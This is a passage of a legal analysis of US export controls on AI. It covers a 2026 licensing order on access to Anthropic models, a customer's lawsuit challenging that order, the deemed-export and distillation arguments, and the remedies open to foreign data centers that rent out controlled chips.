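Nobody appears to have sued over the chip rules themselves. The closest case concerns the letter of 12 June 2026 that required a license for foreign nationals to use Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the requirement an unprecedented use of export-control law.

Anthropic did not challenge the order, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion, a California company that makes software for lawyers, has Canadian developers who work from Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) summarizes Legion's argument that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act,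 among other laws.

Part of the dispute is about "deemed exports". If someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, the EAR treat it as an export to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt is a release, because the user never sees the model's weights or code. BIS could reply that rivals can train their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation. The essay counters that engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, yet the EAR do not treat sharing that version with a foreign national as a deemed export.

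The essay also notes that BIS relied on a section about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, though its order covered foreign nationals of every country. That mismatch may be the best evidence that BIS plainly exceeded its powers. Legion's argument that the models are "informational materials" looks weaker, because the exemption for such materials limits the President's sanctions powers, and the export statute has no equivalent exemption.

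The court may never decide these questions. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Courts normally dismiss a case once there is no order left to cancel, although Legion could argue that BIS might impose similar controls again. No ruling on the merits is known. A suit over chip controls may likewise have to come from a customer, since suppliers depend on BIS for licenses.

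### Chips that foreigners already own

American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. Congress did so in the Export Control Reform Act, which covers reexports and transfers within foreign countries. A Japanese company that owns H100s therefore has a weak argument that American law cannot apply to them, and a better argument that renting them out is not a transfer.

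A foreign court might refuse to apply American export controls to a company in its own country. During the 1982 dispute over the Soviet gas pipeline, the Dutch subsidiary of a Texas company refused to deliver equipment because of the American embargo. In *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles v. Sensor Nederland* (1982), a court in The Hague ordered it to deliver. The court held that neither the subsidiary's American ownership nor the effects on the United States justified applying the embargo to a Dutch company. BIS bases its authority over accelerators on the American technology in them, which is a stronger connection, but no foreign court appears to have considered whether that authority extends to rented chips.

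European law currently gives data centers little protection from American law. The EU's 1996 blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with certain American laws, but its annex mainly lists laws concerning Cuba and Iran. The EU could add § 744.24 to that list. A German data center would then have to either drop its Chinese tenants and face a European penalty, or keep them and risk American action against its chip supply.

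The Constitution forbids the government to take property without paying for it, so an American company that owns a data center in Malaysia might claim compensation for lost Chinese contracts, but precedent is against such a claim. In *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), a federal appeals court held that a gun importer had no property right in import permits that the government had revoked. The claim is also weaker because the company keeps its chips and can rent them to someone else.

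Data center owners have a stronger defense if BIS tries to penalize them for rentals that ended before November 2026, because the government must give fair notice of what it forbids before it imposes a penalty. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court threw out sanctions against broadcasters because the FCC had tightened its indecency policy after the programs aired. Owners could cite that case alongside BIS's 2009 opinion on cloud computing.
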